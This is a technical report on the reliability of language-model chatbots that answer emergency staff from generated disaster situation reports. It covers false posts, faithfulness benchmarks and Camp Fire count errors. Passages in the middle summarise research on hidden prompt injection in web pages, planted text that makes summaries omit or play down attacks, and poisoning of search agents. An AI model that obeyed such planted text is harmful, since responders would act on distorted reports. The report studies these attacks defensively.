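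One method uses PAGER, a US Geological Survey service that estimates shaking, deaths and economic losses soon after an earthquake. A language model reads each post along with the estimates for its location, then scores how plausible the claim is, from 1 to 5, and its confidence in that score, from 0 to 100. The system sorts the posts into four groups by these scores and writes separate reports, so staff can tell likely claims from odd ones that need checking. A post about collapsed buildings where PAGER estimates only light shaking would probably get a low plausibility score, but the researchers keep it because local damage can differ from the estimate.

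They applied the method to more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes. The evaluation measures whether the scores vary, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of posts with plausibility score k. If every post gets the same score, H is 0. But a model that assigned the five scores evenly at random would reach the maximum, log₂ 5, or about 2.32. High entropy means that the scores vary, and is therefore not evidence that the model can tell true posts from false ones. Douglas and colleagues say they did not assess factual correctness. Their method can also miss false casualty figures, since a false death toll of the expected size would look plausible.

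### False posts

Invented casualty figures have already sent responders to the wrong place. Euronews (2024) reported that, after the 2024 floods in Valencia, posts falsely claimed that 86, 258 or 1,000 people had died in a shopping centre's car park. The claims prompted a national police rescue operation, but police said they had no reports of deaths or of anyone inside. A report generated at the time could have listed the car park as a major incident, citing real posts, and a chatbot that answered faithfully from that report would have repeated the false claim.

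False claims can also obstruct aid. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026) describes rumours in South Sudan that agencies were handing out poisoned food. People avoided the aid, and threats against local staff temporarily disrupted operations.

Filtering out posts written by AI would not solve this. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) took 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three further versions of each: a proofread copy, an AI-written post with the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI post. It then tested whether detectors could identify the AI-written posts. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI post a higher score than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 14 ready-made configurations scored between 0.402 and 0.517. At a setting meant to keep false alarms low, the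 best detector caught 3.6% of the AI posts.

Training one AI-text detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817. But a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, scored 0.784 on a closely related comparison, so the trained detector was probably relying heavily on formatting. Knowing whether AI wrote a post also doesn't establish whether the post is true, since a trapped resident may use AI to translate a call for help and anyone can invent a death toll without it. Zhou and Zhan recommend corroborating the claims instead.

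Models that write reports are poor at doing this unprompted. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search for evidence over many steps and then write a report. None of the reports adopted the chosen false conclusion when the sources contained no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when they contained one. The share was 40.5% when the misleading material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before writing. A system that writes directly from a sample of posts has no research stage in which other evidence could displace a false claim, so the higher figure may be the better guide for it.

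The tasks were general research questions, and the false documents resembled published research by default. Documents written like social media posts were less persuasive, at 37.5% against 61.0% for those written like papers. When asked to verify the documents separately, all three models behind the agents had correctly classed them as misleading. A developer could therefore have the model check important claims before it starts writing. Instructions to verify evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report helped one system, but even with both, between 15% and 62% of its reports adopted the false conclusion.

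### Planted text

Some text is written to influence a model rather than a human reader. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that real web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% of these instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. A supervisor who checks a source by looking at the page would miss these hidden instructions.

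Planted text may cause a report to omit something rather than state something false. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that classify and summarise computer security logs, and found summaries much more vulnerable to planted text than classifications. In one setting, 96% of the planted texts led the model to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act, although the summaries almost never included an explicit false label. Security logs differ from disaster posts, but if planted text caused a disaster report to omit a gas leak, every sentence in the report could still pass a claim check.

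False claims and planted instructions can affect the report while the software gathers posts and writes it. After that the report is fixed, and a chatbot that reads only that report runs no new searches that could bring in more.

A chatbot that searches the web for each question can still pick up text planted to mislead it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search live pages, including Reddit and Wikipedia. In their simulations, the agents cited planted text in 38% to 51% of their reports. Excluding pages that users can edit prevented this but made the reports worse. That defence would leave a system whose only sources are public posts with nothing to summarise.

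A fixed report keeps out corrections as well as new false material. An officer in Valencia who queried an early report an hour after the police statement would still have read about deaths in the car park. Staff therefore need to regenerate the report, but each new version could introduce false material.

A report can also repeat errors from its previous version. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write successive rounds of short articles about 12 facts, working from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one branch, each writer also received the previous round's articles, while in the other, each received more outside material instead. In the last round, which had 96 articles per branch, complete false claims appeared in seven more articles in the branch that reused articles (7.29 percentage points), but eight fewer articles openly endorsed them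 (8.33 points).

The effect is small, but it matters for a chatbot. A sentence such as "Some posts claim 1,000 deaths, which police have not confirmed" does not present the number as true, but it still makes the number available to the chatbot. When an officer asks how many people died, the chatbot may give the number without saying that police have not confirmed it.

Leaving the old report out of the next one's sources would stop it from passing on errors directly, but that may not be enough. When Liu replaced the false details in earlier articles with vaguer wording, the models reproduced the errors about as often as before, because false accounts were still coming in from outside. A supervisor who deletes the claim about car park deaths from a report also has to keep posts making that claim out of the next report's sources.

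## How often models depart from a document they are given

Published tests differ widely on how often models depart from a document, and therefore on how much copying and checking are needed. In late 2025, one model failed on 3.3% of summaries and another on about 70% of long answers. Much of that gap comes from differences in the tasks and in the automatic judges that scored the results.

### FACTS Grounding

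FACTS Grounding is Google's test of whether a long answer stays within a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it in December 2024 with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same examples and new judges.

Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words), a request that a model can answer from it, and an instruction to use nothing else. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. In one example, the document is a legal text of about 1,600 tokens on marijuana prosecutions, and the question is what a particular US appeals court concluded.

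Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response. They fail it if even one claim lacks support in the document. They also fail evasive responses, because a model could otherwise score well by committing itself to nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, for example, a model might reply only that the company "faced challenges". The final score is the average of the two judges' results. These are the December 2025 scores for ten of the fifteen models:

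| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Later models may do better, but Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

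A score of 74.2% also doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's statements are fabrications. Some of the failures are evasions, and a single bad claim fails a long response. If a response makes 15 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 15 are supported is:

0.98¹⁵ = 0.74

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published precision and recall figures imply the counts below. People rated 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded.

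| Judge | Grounded responses passed, of 252 | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 183 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 249 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 223 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 198 | 19 |

On average, the version 2 judges passed 70% of these responses and the version 1 judges passed 86%, while people passed 79%, so the current scores are probably too harsh, and the older ones were too generous. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, give Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the earlier leaderboard as 88.3%, 14 points above its version 2 score on the same questions.

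Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which came second and third, also judged their own responses. Models tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues used two judges to reduce this bias, but that doesn't remove it.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard measures a narrower task. Each model is given an article and asked for a summary that uses only the information in it and is no longer than a fifth of its length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarise it. The commercial version of HHEM, Vectara's own checker, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as fabrications.

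The published rate covers only the articles that a model summarised. Refusing difficult articles could therefore lower a model's rate, so Vectara also reports the share of articles each model summarised.

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores on Vectara's original leaderboard, which used 1,000 articles. Vectara replaced these with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are straightforward, such as a news article on panic attacks, and the rest are more complex, such as a manual explaining how an electronic device's pins control its startup.

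Fabrication rates rose sharply on the new articles. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. A 3,000-word situation report is short by the standard of these articles, but a page of counts by town and hour may resemble the device manual more than the news article.

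All these rates depend on an automatic checker, HHEM, and a low rate could mean that a model fabricates little or that HHEM misses many of the fabrications. Vectara also sells HHEM and a program that corrects fabrications, and it advertises both at the end of its announcement of the results. It keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically for the test but also prevents outsiders from rescoring the summaries.

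Vectara's second leaderboard uses FaithJudge, the judge that is given labelled examples, and Tamber and colleagues extended it beyond summaries to answering questions and describing data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates of departure from the source of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. A developer copying the Camp Fire system today could therefore probably reduce departures from the report just by replacing GPT-4o.

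Vectara's figures suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, depart from the text more often. The other leaderboards don't show a consistent pattern. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which do, did far better. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 9.8%, lower than GPT-4.1's. The models compared also differ in many ways other than whether they reason.

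### Adding facts that the document lacks

A leaderboard score combines several kinds of failure that call for different remedies. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) separated some of them in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They gave nine models with publicly available weights short lists of facts and asked them to rewrite each list as one or a few sentences. The facts were about local Czech and Slovak subjects, which models are less likely to have learned in training.

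The 2,847 lists were true, false or fictional. The researchers made the false lists by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and the fictional ones by using invented details of the same kinds. The models first classified each list as true, false or fictional, so that the researchers could compare a model's errors with its classifications. The models then wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the results. On a sample held back for checking, it gave the same score as people 71% of the time.

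The share of outputs with unsupported additions depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Model size | Facts it took to be true | Facts it took to be fictional | Facts it took to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 1.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Small | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

Facts about this morning's flood are as new to a model as fictional ones, so the middle column may be the best guide for a report chatbot. That column matters most to an agency that wants to run a small model on a laptop in case communications fail. The study doesn't separate additions that came from the model's training data from those that were fabricated. The difference matters little to an officer, who can't trace either kind to the report.

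### Overriding the document

A model may also replace a figure in the document with one learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout an input that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and the model wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

Models rarely departed from the document they were given. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the average faithfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was only 0.05 lower for false facts than for true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro judging the same outputs, the drop was 0.18. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with people less often than Kimi K3 did, so the larger drop probably comes from the judge. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative made almost no difference.

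Older experiments gave very different results. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept to what they remembered 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in a passage. When Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent text that contradicted what they remembered, the models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A model should therefore follow a report more closely when the toll is the same throughout than when somebody has updated it in one paragraph but not in another.

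According to the same paper, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 questions that it could answer from memory, along with plausible text that contradicted the right answer. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. A report chatbot ought to follow its report even when it conflicts with what the model remembers, but it will then also repeat a wrong figure that it could have recognised as wrong.

A more elaborate prompt may reduce departures from the document. Yaron and colleagues prompted models to recall information about a subject from their training, compare it with the document, and follow the document even where it contradicted established facts. On the first 100 public FACTS Grounding questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 88.3% to 93.3%. The sample is small, and Yaron and colleagues work for a company that uses this method in its products. For a situation report, it would be better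 for the chatbot to give the report's figure and mention the conflict, because a figure that contradicts everything the model learned in training might be a typing error.

### Answering when the document is silent

Neither leaderboard measures how often a model invents an answer when the document doesn't contain one, because every FACTS Grounding request can be answered from its document and the other leaderboard tests summaries, which don't require an answer. The closest evidence is the copying test by Recski and colleagues, in which Mistral often extracted text from irrelevant passages. *MemoReason* (2026) mentions another test, NeoQA, which checks whether models rely on memory when the retrieved documents don't contain enough information.

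*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they have no document to consult. It used 350 short questions about things that were either invented or very obscure. One asked for the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, which doesn't exist, and another for the dimensions of a real work by a little-known artist. In art and research papers, the two subjects that allowed a direct comparison, models were more likely to decline to answer about invented items and more likely to make up an answer about obscure ones.

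Fan and colleagues suggest that training data contains a few traces of an obscure subject, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. If the same is true when a model has a report, the risk that it departs from the report may be greatest for a town that appears only a little in its training data. Asked about missing people in a place that flooded badly ten years ago, the model could answer with a number from the earlier flood.

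Reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

### Drifting over a long conversation

The main HalluHard test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in coding, the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge opens the sources and counts a claim as a fabrication if the source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages and functions.

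The average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, it was 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. Search did more to make the citations real than to make them accurate. On research questions, it reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still went beyond what their source supported.

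Rates rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues argue that a model sees its own earlier mistakes in the conversation and builds on them. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Rates fell in coding, apparently because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

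The researchers chose difficult questions and supplied no document, so their rates are far too high to apply to a chatbot with a short report. Errors could still spread in the same way. If a chatbot wrongly tells an officer that 85 homes flooded across all of Westbeck, that answer is part of its input when the officer asks how many crews the town needs.

A developer can limit this by sending the report again with each question and leaving out the chatbot's earlier answers. The software should keep the officer's earlier questions so that the chatbot can interpret a follow-up such as "And in Westbeck?"

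HalluHard also compares the same model with and without reasoning, which the leaderboards don't. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 fabricated 46.4% of its claims with reasoning off and 25.7% to 33.5% with it on, depending on the setting. DeepSeek's two versions performed about equally across all subjects. Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates on Vectara's leaderboard, although it could affect summaries differently.

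### Changing a figure to see which one returns

The answers Belcastro and colleagues published about deaths and destroyed homes in the Camp Fire could have come from either the report or GPT-4o's training.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) sets out a simple way to tell the two apart. Its own method stores a document in a small add-on to the model instead of in the prompt, but the test works equally well for a report in a prompt. The tester makes two copies of a document that differ in one fact, such as a name, number or date, and asks the same question about each. For the Camp Fire report, the steps could be:

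1. Ask the model how many people died without giving it the report. If it gives the real toll, it can answer from memory.
2. Make two copies of the report. Change the number of deaths to 97 in one and 104 in the other, so that neither matches the real toll.
3. Make the same change everywhere the figure appears, including in words, totals and percentages. Otherwise, the model could read the old figure, or work it out, from another sentence.
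4. Ask the same question about each copy in a new conversation, and record which figure returns.

| Answers for the two copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 97, then 104 | The model read the figure in each copy. |
| The real toll both times | The model answered from memory. |
| Some other number | The model fabricated a figure or took the wrong one from the report. |
| No figure | The model missed one that was there. |

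One pair of copies proves little, so the tester should repeat this with many figures. If the original figure never returns in n independent tests, the highest rate p that is still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 50 tests, p is about 6%. Reducing p to 1% takes about 300 tests. Software can make the changes and compare the answers, so 300 tests are practical for a short report.

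Variations on the test cover other failures. A tester can delete the figure instead of changing it, and the chatbot should then decline to answer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* also describes replacing the report with an unrelated document. If a chatbot is given a report on an earthquake and asked how many homes the Camp Fire destroyed, it should reply that it can't find the number, even if the model could supply it from its training.

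*MemoReason* compares two sets of documents made from the same templates, one filled with real details and the other with fictitious ones, so the structure of the text and the logic of the questions stay the same. Some earlier benchmarks compared a fictitious set with an unrelated factual one, so a gap in scores could mean only that one set was harder. *MemoReason* reports lower performance on the fictitious examples. A developer who tests a chatbot only on past disasters may therefore overestimate how well it will handle a new one.

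### What the tests leave out

None of these tests resembles an operations centre during an emergency. They use fixed documents, but staff may replace a situation report several times a day, and one version may contain both the morning's toll and the evening's. People and models wrote the questions without time pressure, so the tests don't show how a chatbot responds when an officer types "missing harnley??" between phone calls.

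These tests also include few short questions about counts. FACTS Grounding uses long answers, and Vectara uses summaries. A question such as "How many homes flooded in Harnley?" should be easier because the answer may contain only one claim, but that claim needs the exact number with the right place, time and category. The tests don't report errors in counts separately, and their scores give a wrong death toll no more weight than other factual errors.

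The experiment by Kochelka and colleagues comes closest to answering from a situation report, since it uses short lists of facts and short outputs. When large models treated the facts as fictional, the five kinds of content error, such as unsupported additions and wrong names, added up to at most 3.6% of outputs. That figure includes the difficult Upper Sorbian texts and lists of up to nine facts. An error rate of about 2% for short answers in English is therefore plausible for a good model, but it remains an assumption until somebody tests it on situation reports.

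### What a small error rate means over a shift

If each answer has a probability p of departing from the report, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in n questions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an officer who asks 30 questions during a shift, with an error rate of 2%, this gives:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

An officer has a 45% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, even though 98% of answers are faithful. The table shows how this chance changes with the error rate and the number of questions.

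| Error rate per answer | 10 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep the chance of at least one unfaithful answer in 30 questions below 5%, the error rate would have to be no more than about 0.17%, or one answer in nearly 600. If ten officers in a centre each ask 30 questions per shift, a rate of 2% produces an average of six unfaithful answers per shift. This does not include answers that repeat errors in the report.

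Errors in practice won't be fully independent, because officers ask similar questions and a model that misreads a sentence once may misread it again. Suppose the 30 questions in a shift come from three officers who each ask the same ten, and the chatbot gives all three the same answers. The chance of at least one error falls from 45% to 18%, but each error then reaches three people, who may take the matching answers as confirmation.

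## How casualty and damage counts go wrong

The two answers with figures that Belcastro and colleagues published about the 2018 Camp Fire can be checked against official counts. The questions were about the town of Paradise, but most official counts also include the nearby communities of Concow and Magalia, which the fire burned through as well.

| Subject | The chatbot's figure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
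| Houses destroyed in Paradise | About 13,972 | This is the count for the whole fire. The town lost about 11,000. |
| Victims in Paradise | 85 deaths, most of them in the town | This is the toll for the whole fire. The answer has no figure for the town. |
| People missing at the peak | Over 600 | The sheriff's list reached at least 1,276. |

### Homes destroyed in Paradise

The figure of 13,972 comes from damage inspections by CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency. *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2021) lists 13,696 single residences and 276 multiple residences destroyed across the whole fire, a total of 13,972.

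The town's own loss was smaller. The Town of Paradise's *2022-2030 Housing Element Update* (2022) lists 13,091 homes in 2018 and 1,720 in 2019, a fall of 11,371. *Paradise, Calif. burned in 2018* (Haney, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, also gives about 11,000. The chatbot's answer was about 2,600 homes, or 23%, too high, and exceeded the number of homes in the town before the fire.

An officer who used this count to divide search teams between communities would send too many to Paradise. If the officer then added a separate count for Magalia and Concow, they would count about 2,600 homes twice.

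People make similar mistakes. The Town of Paradise's *Consolidated Plan*, a five-year housing plan, puts the loss at "approximately 90% of the Town of Paradise's housing stock - over 13,000 housing units". Ninety per cent of 13,091 is about 11,800, so 13,000 makes sense only as the size of the whole stock. A reader could easily take it for the loss. The plan also gives 87 deaths, although the final official toll is 85. Haney has the right figure for homes but puts the whole fire's 85 deaths in the same sentence, as if everyone had died in the town. A language model could copy such mistakes from its training data or from social media posts.

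### Deaths and missing people

When the user asked how many victims there were in Paradise, the chatbot gave 85 deaths and added that most were in the town. The addition helpfully shows that 85 isn't the town's own toll, but the user still doesn't have that number. At one briefing, the sheriff named five victims, four from Paradise and one from Magalia, according to KQED's *After Search of 18,000 Sites* (2018). A better answer would have been, "The report gives 85 deaths for the whole fire and no separate figure for Paradise."

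The same answer put the number of missing people at over 600 at the height of the disaster. The chatbot was faithful to the report, whose published excerpt contains the same claim, but the claim is false. The sheriff's list grew from 631 names on 15 November 2018 to 1,276 two days later, and one newspaper gives a higher peak.

Nobody can identify a peak until the numbers have fallen. A person who posted on 15 November that 631 people were missing was right, but could not have known whether the list would grow. If GPT-4o took the figure from such a post, it turned a current count into a maximum by adding "at its peak". The posts could also date from later, when the list was shrinking, or the people who wrote them could have mistakenly called the figure the peak.

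The report's sentence on missing people also includes the phrase "thousands unaccounted for". That may be right as a total, because Maranghides and colleagues record that the authorities eventually located 3,266 missing people. Over several weeks, far more people can be listed as missing than are on the list on any one day. An officer deciding how many detectives to assign needs the current number, while someone reviewing the response afterwards may need the total.

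### Where the wrong house figure may have come from

The published excerpt of the report doesn't include the number of homes. Belcastro and colleagues describe the answers as drawn directly from the report, but the slip could have entered in four ways:

- A post may have placed all 13,972 homes in Paradise.
- GPT-4o may have attached the count to Paradise while writing the report, because the prompt asked for a report on one city.
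- The chatbot may have attached it to Paradise while answering a question that named the town.
- The chatbot may have taken the figure from its training data.

Checking the chatbot's claims against the report could catch the error only in the third case, or in the fourth if the report had no such figure. Reading the full report would show whether the mistake was already there, and testing the model with altered copies of the report would show whether it was answering from memory.

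The chatbot's answer about victims cites posts 1 and 2. In the published extracts, the posts with those numbers are about roads and escape routes, while the report's sentence about 600 missing people cites posts 10 and 11. The chatbot may have renumbered its references, but readers can't tell, so they can't use the citations to check the answer.

### How the official counts moved

The official figures changed for weeks after the fire started on 8 November. The table combines the counts above with later ones from KQED and CapRadio, a public radio station, and with an earlier count of homes from another KQED article. A dash means the table has no figure for that date, not that the count was zero.

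| Date in 2018 | Deaths | People unaccounted for | Homes destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | – | 631 | – |
| A Friday in mid-November | – | – | 9,844 |
| 17 November | – | 1,276 | – |
| Late November | 88 | 196 | – |
| 5 December | 85 | 11 | – |
| 11 December | – | 3 | – |
| 16 December | 86 | – | 13,972 |
| Final count | 85 | – | 13,972 |

The count of burned homes rose by 4,128 between mid-November and mid-December, although most of the destruction took place in the first 24 hours of the fire. The count probably rose because inspectors had covered more of the burned area, not because more homes had burned.

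The count of missing people could also rise without anyone else going missing. In late November it grew by 38 in a few days because, the sheriff explained, detectives were working through a backlog of earlier reports.

The death toll fell from 88 to 85 after investigators found that one person's remains were in several bags. CapRadio then reported at least 86 deaths in mid-December, before the toll settled at 85. Software that always kept the highest toll, or rejected any fall as an error, would have kept the wrong figure of 88.

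Keeping the newest figure is a better rule, but the software needs the right date for each figure. CapRadio updated its page on 16 December, but the number of missing people on that page was from 11 December and the linked list of names was from 7 December. A program that gave every figure the page's date would make the number of missing people look five days newer than it was.

### What happens to a report fixed on one day

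One way to measure the error in an ageing report is:

error = (figure in the report − current figure) / current figure

An old report can be adequate for one question and badly misleading for another. A report from 15 November that listed 631 missing people would have been 51% too low two days later, because the list had doubled. A report from late November listed 196 missing people, which by 5 December would have been nearly 18 times the current number. Its toll of 88 deaths would have been only 3.5% too high.

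Showing the date of each figure helps, but an officer still can't tell from it how much the number is likely to have changed. A developer could also set a maximum age for each kind of figure, perhaps a few hours for missing people and a day for deaths. When a figure was past its limit, the chatbot would start its answer with the figure's age: "This count is 46 hours old. The sheriff's office has the current list." A warning that appears only on old figures is probably more useful than one on every answer.

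A date can mislead when a count lags behind the damage. "9,844 homes destroyed as of Friday" suggests that the 4,128 homes added to the count later were still standing on Friday, although most had probably burned a week earlier. "Inspectors had found 9,844 destroyed homes by Friday" avoids this. If the inspection was incomplete, the report should include that too, because an officer planning shelter needs to allow for uninspected homes.

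### Right numbers in the wrong place or category

The two false Camp Fire claims seem to attach the wrong description to real official numbers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a model judge that sorts errors in financial summaries into ten types. These include wrong numbers, facts attached to the wrong entity, confused dates, merged claims and omitted qualifiers. The claim about homes fits the wrong-entity type, and the claim about missing people fits the confused-dates type.

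Location errors can begin in the source material. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025) examined 12 US counties affected by Hurricane Irma or California wildfires. It compared official losses with those that people and language models inferred from online sources. Wrong location tags sometimes misled the models.

A document that covers several events can cause the same problem. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, tested models on news for the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff record details such as the place and casualties of each attack. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recorded details of the wrong event when it read news digests. Splitting digests into sections about single events helped the model group documents correctly, raising its F1 score from 0.35 to 0.63. A post that covers several fires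 needs to be split in the same way before a model extracts a death toll from it.

A number can also have the right place and date but the wrong category. The damage inspections of the Camp Fire support at least four different totals:

| Buildings counted | Destroyed | Damaged or destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Residences | 13,972 | 14,486 |
| All structures | 18,804 | 19,558 |

Inspectors classed a building as destroyed if more than half of it was damaged. The total of 18,804 structures includes 4,286 minor ones, such as detached garages and sheds, so it would overstate the number of households that need shelter. The count of residences would understate that number, because it counts a building with several homes as one residence.

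The same label can mean different things in different sources. In the inspectors' scheme, "affected" is the lowest level of damage, from 1% to 9% of a building. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that interpret satellite images, uses "affected" for every building with any damage, including destroyed ones. A model that combined the two sources by matching labels would add counts of different things.

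How a death is classified also depends on its cause. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* found that social media and news outlets reported deaths in Orange County, Florida, during Hurricane Irma, but the official loss database recorded none there. That database counts direct losses conservatively, while the press may include deaths less certainly linked to the storm. Both figures can be defensible, but a chatbot has to tell the officer which one it is using.

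### Missing data read as zero

A blank in a table can mean that there was no injury or damage, or that nobody has checked. A model that turns the table into full sentences has to state one or the other, and it may write "no damage" for an unchecked area because that reads more smoothly than an explanation of the gap.

Tehrani and colleagues prevent one kind of counting error by keeping the number of buildings separate from the number with a damage label. One of their flood scenes has 51 buildings, of which 45 have labels: 27 undamaged, 7 with minor damage, 7 with major damage and 4 destroyed. The condition of the other 6 is unknown.

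If a program counted the 6 unassessed buildings as undamaged, it would report 33 undamaged buildings instead of 27. The share of damaged buildings would fall from 40% of those assessed (18 of 45) to 35% of all buildings (18 of 51). The real share could be from 35% to 47%, depending on the state of the 6. A careful report would say that 18 of the 45 assessed buildings were damaged and that 6 more were not assessed.

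The gap is much larger for building use, which is known for only 3 of the 51 buildings. Two of those three are residential and one is commercial. That is too few to conclude that two-thirds of the area is residential, or that the flood hasn't reached a clinic or a school.

In the prompt for writing reports from these summaries, Tehrani and colleagues tell the model not to treat a building whose condition is unknown as damaged or undamaged. If a scene has no damage information, the report must say so without implying that there was no damage. They added these rules after reading drafts that handled missing labels ambiguously or overstated the damage. They worked from samples, so they give no error rate for drafts with and without the rules.

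Gu and colleagues measured a related failure. When the news gave no value for a detail such as the number of casualties, the correct entry was "Not Available". Most of the models they tested entered this in only about a quarter of these cases, and only about half of their "Not Available" entries were correct.

At those rates, if the news gave no casualty count for 100 attacks, a model would correctly mark about 25 of the counts as unavailable and supply a value for the other 75. It would also wrongly mark the count as unavailable for about 25 attacks where the news did give one. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, recognised only 3% of the missing values. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason to test a report-writing model on sources with the casualty count removed.

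Developers could label each figure in a situation report as counted, estimated or not yet counted. The chatbot could then answer either "The fire service has checked Osmere and found no flooded homes" or "Nobody has reported on Osmere yet". The second answer might lead an officer to send a crew to look.

### Estimates, minimums and faulty totals

CapRadio's December figure was "at least 86" deaths. If a model shortens this to "86 deaths", it turns a minimum into a final toll. The chatbot's phrase "approximately 13,972 homes" makes an exact count sound like an estimate.

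Evaluations can miss when a generated report drops words such as "at least" and "unconfirmed". Many professional reports mark unconfirmed figures, but the 15-item list that Kumar used to score completeness has no item for this, so a generated report could drop every such word without losing a point. The computer grouping had scattered examples of this marking across several small categories, which never reached the final review.

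Some estimates look like counts because they are whole numbers. Tehrani and colleagues asked models how many buildings a satellite scene contained. The five models without special training were wrong by an average of 66 to 249 buildings. After training on the task, the best model was still wrong by about 25. If a report gave such an estimate as "312 buildings", an officer could reasonably assume that an inspector had counted them, so the report should name the method beside the figure.

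A model could also give a wrong total by correctly adding figures from an incomplete list. The summary of the 51-building scene lists 8 affected buildings in the east, 5 in the north and 2 in the south-west, which add up to 15. The scene has 18 affected buildings, but the list covers only the worst-hit areas.

Adding the dead to the missing is riskier. On 5 December, the authorities had counted 85 dead and 11 people unaccounted for. They had positively identified 43 of the dead and tentatively identified 39, and were still trying to identify the other 3. A chatbot that added 85 and 11 to give a possible toll of 96 could count somebody twice, because unidentified remains may belong to a person on the missing list. It would also treat everyone on the list as dead, although the authorities had already found thousands of people reported missing.

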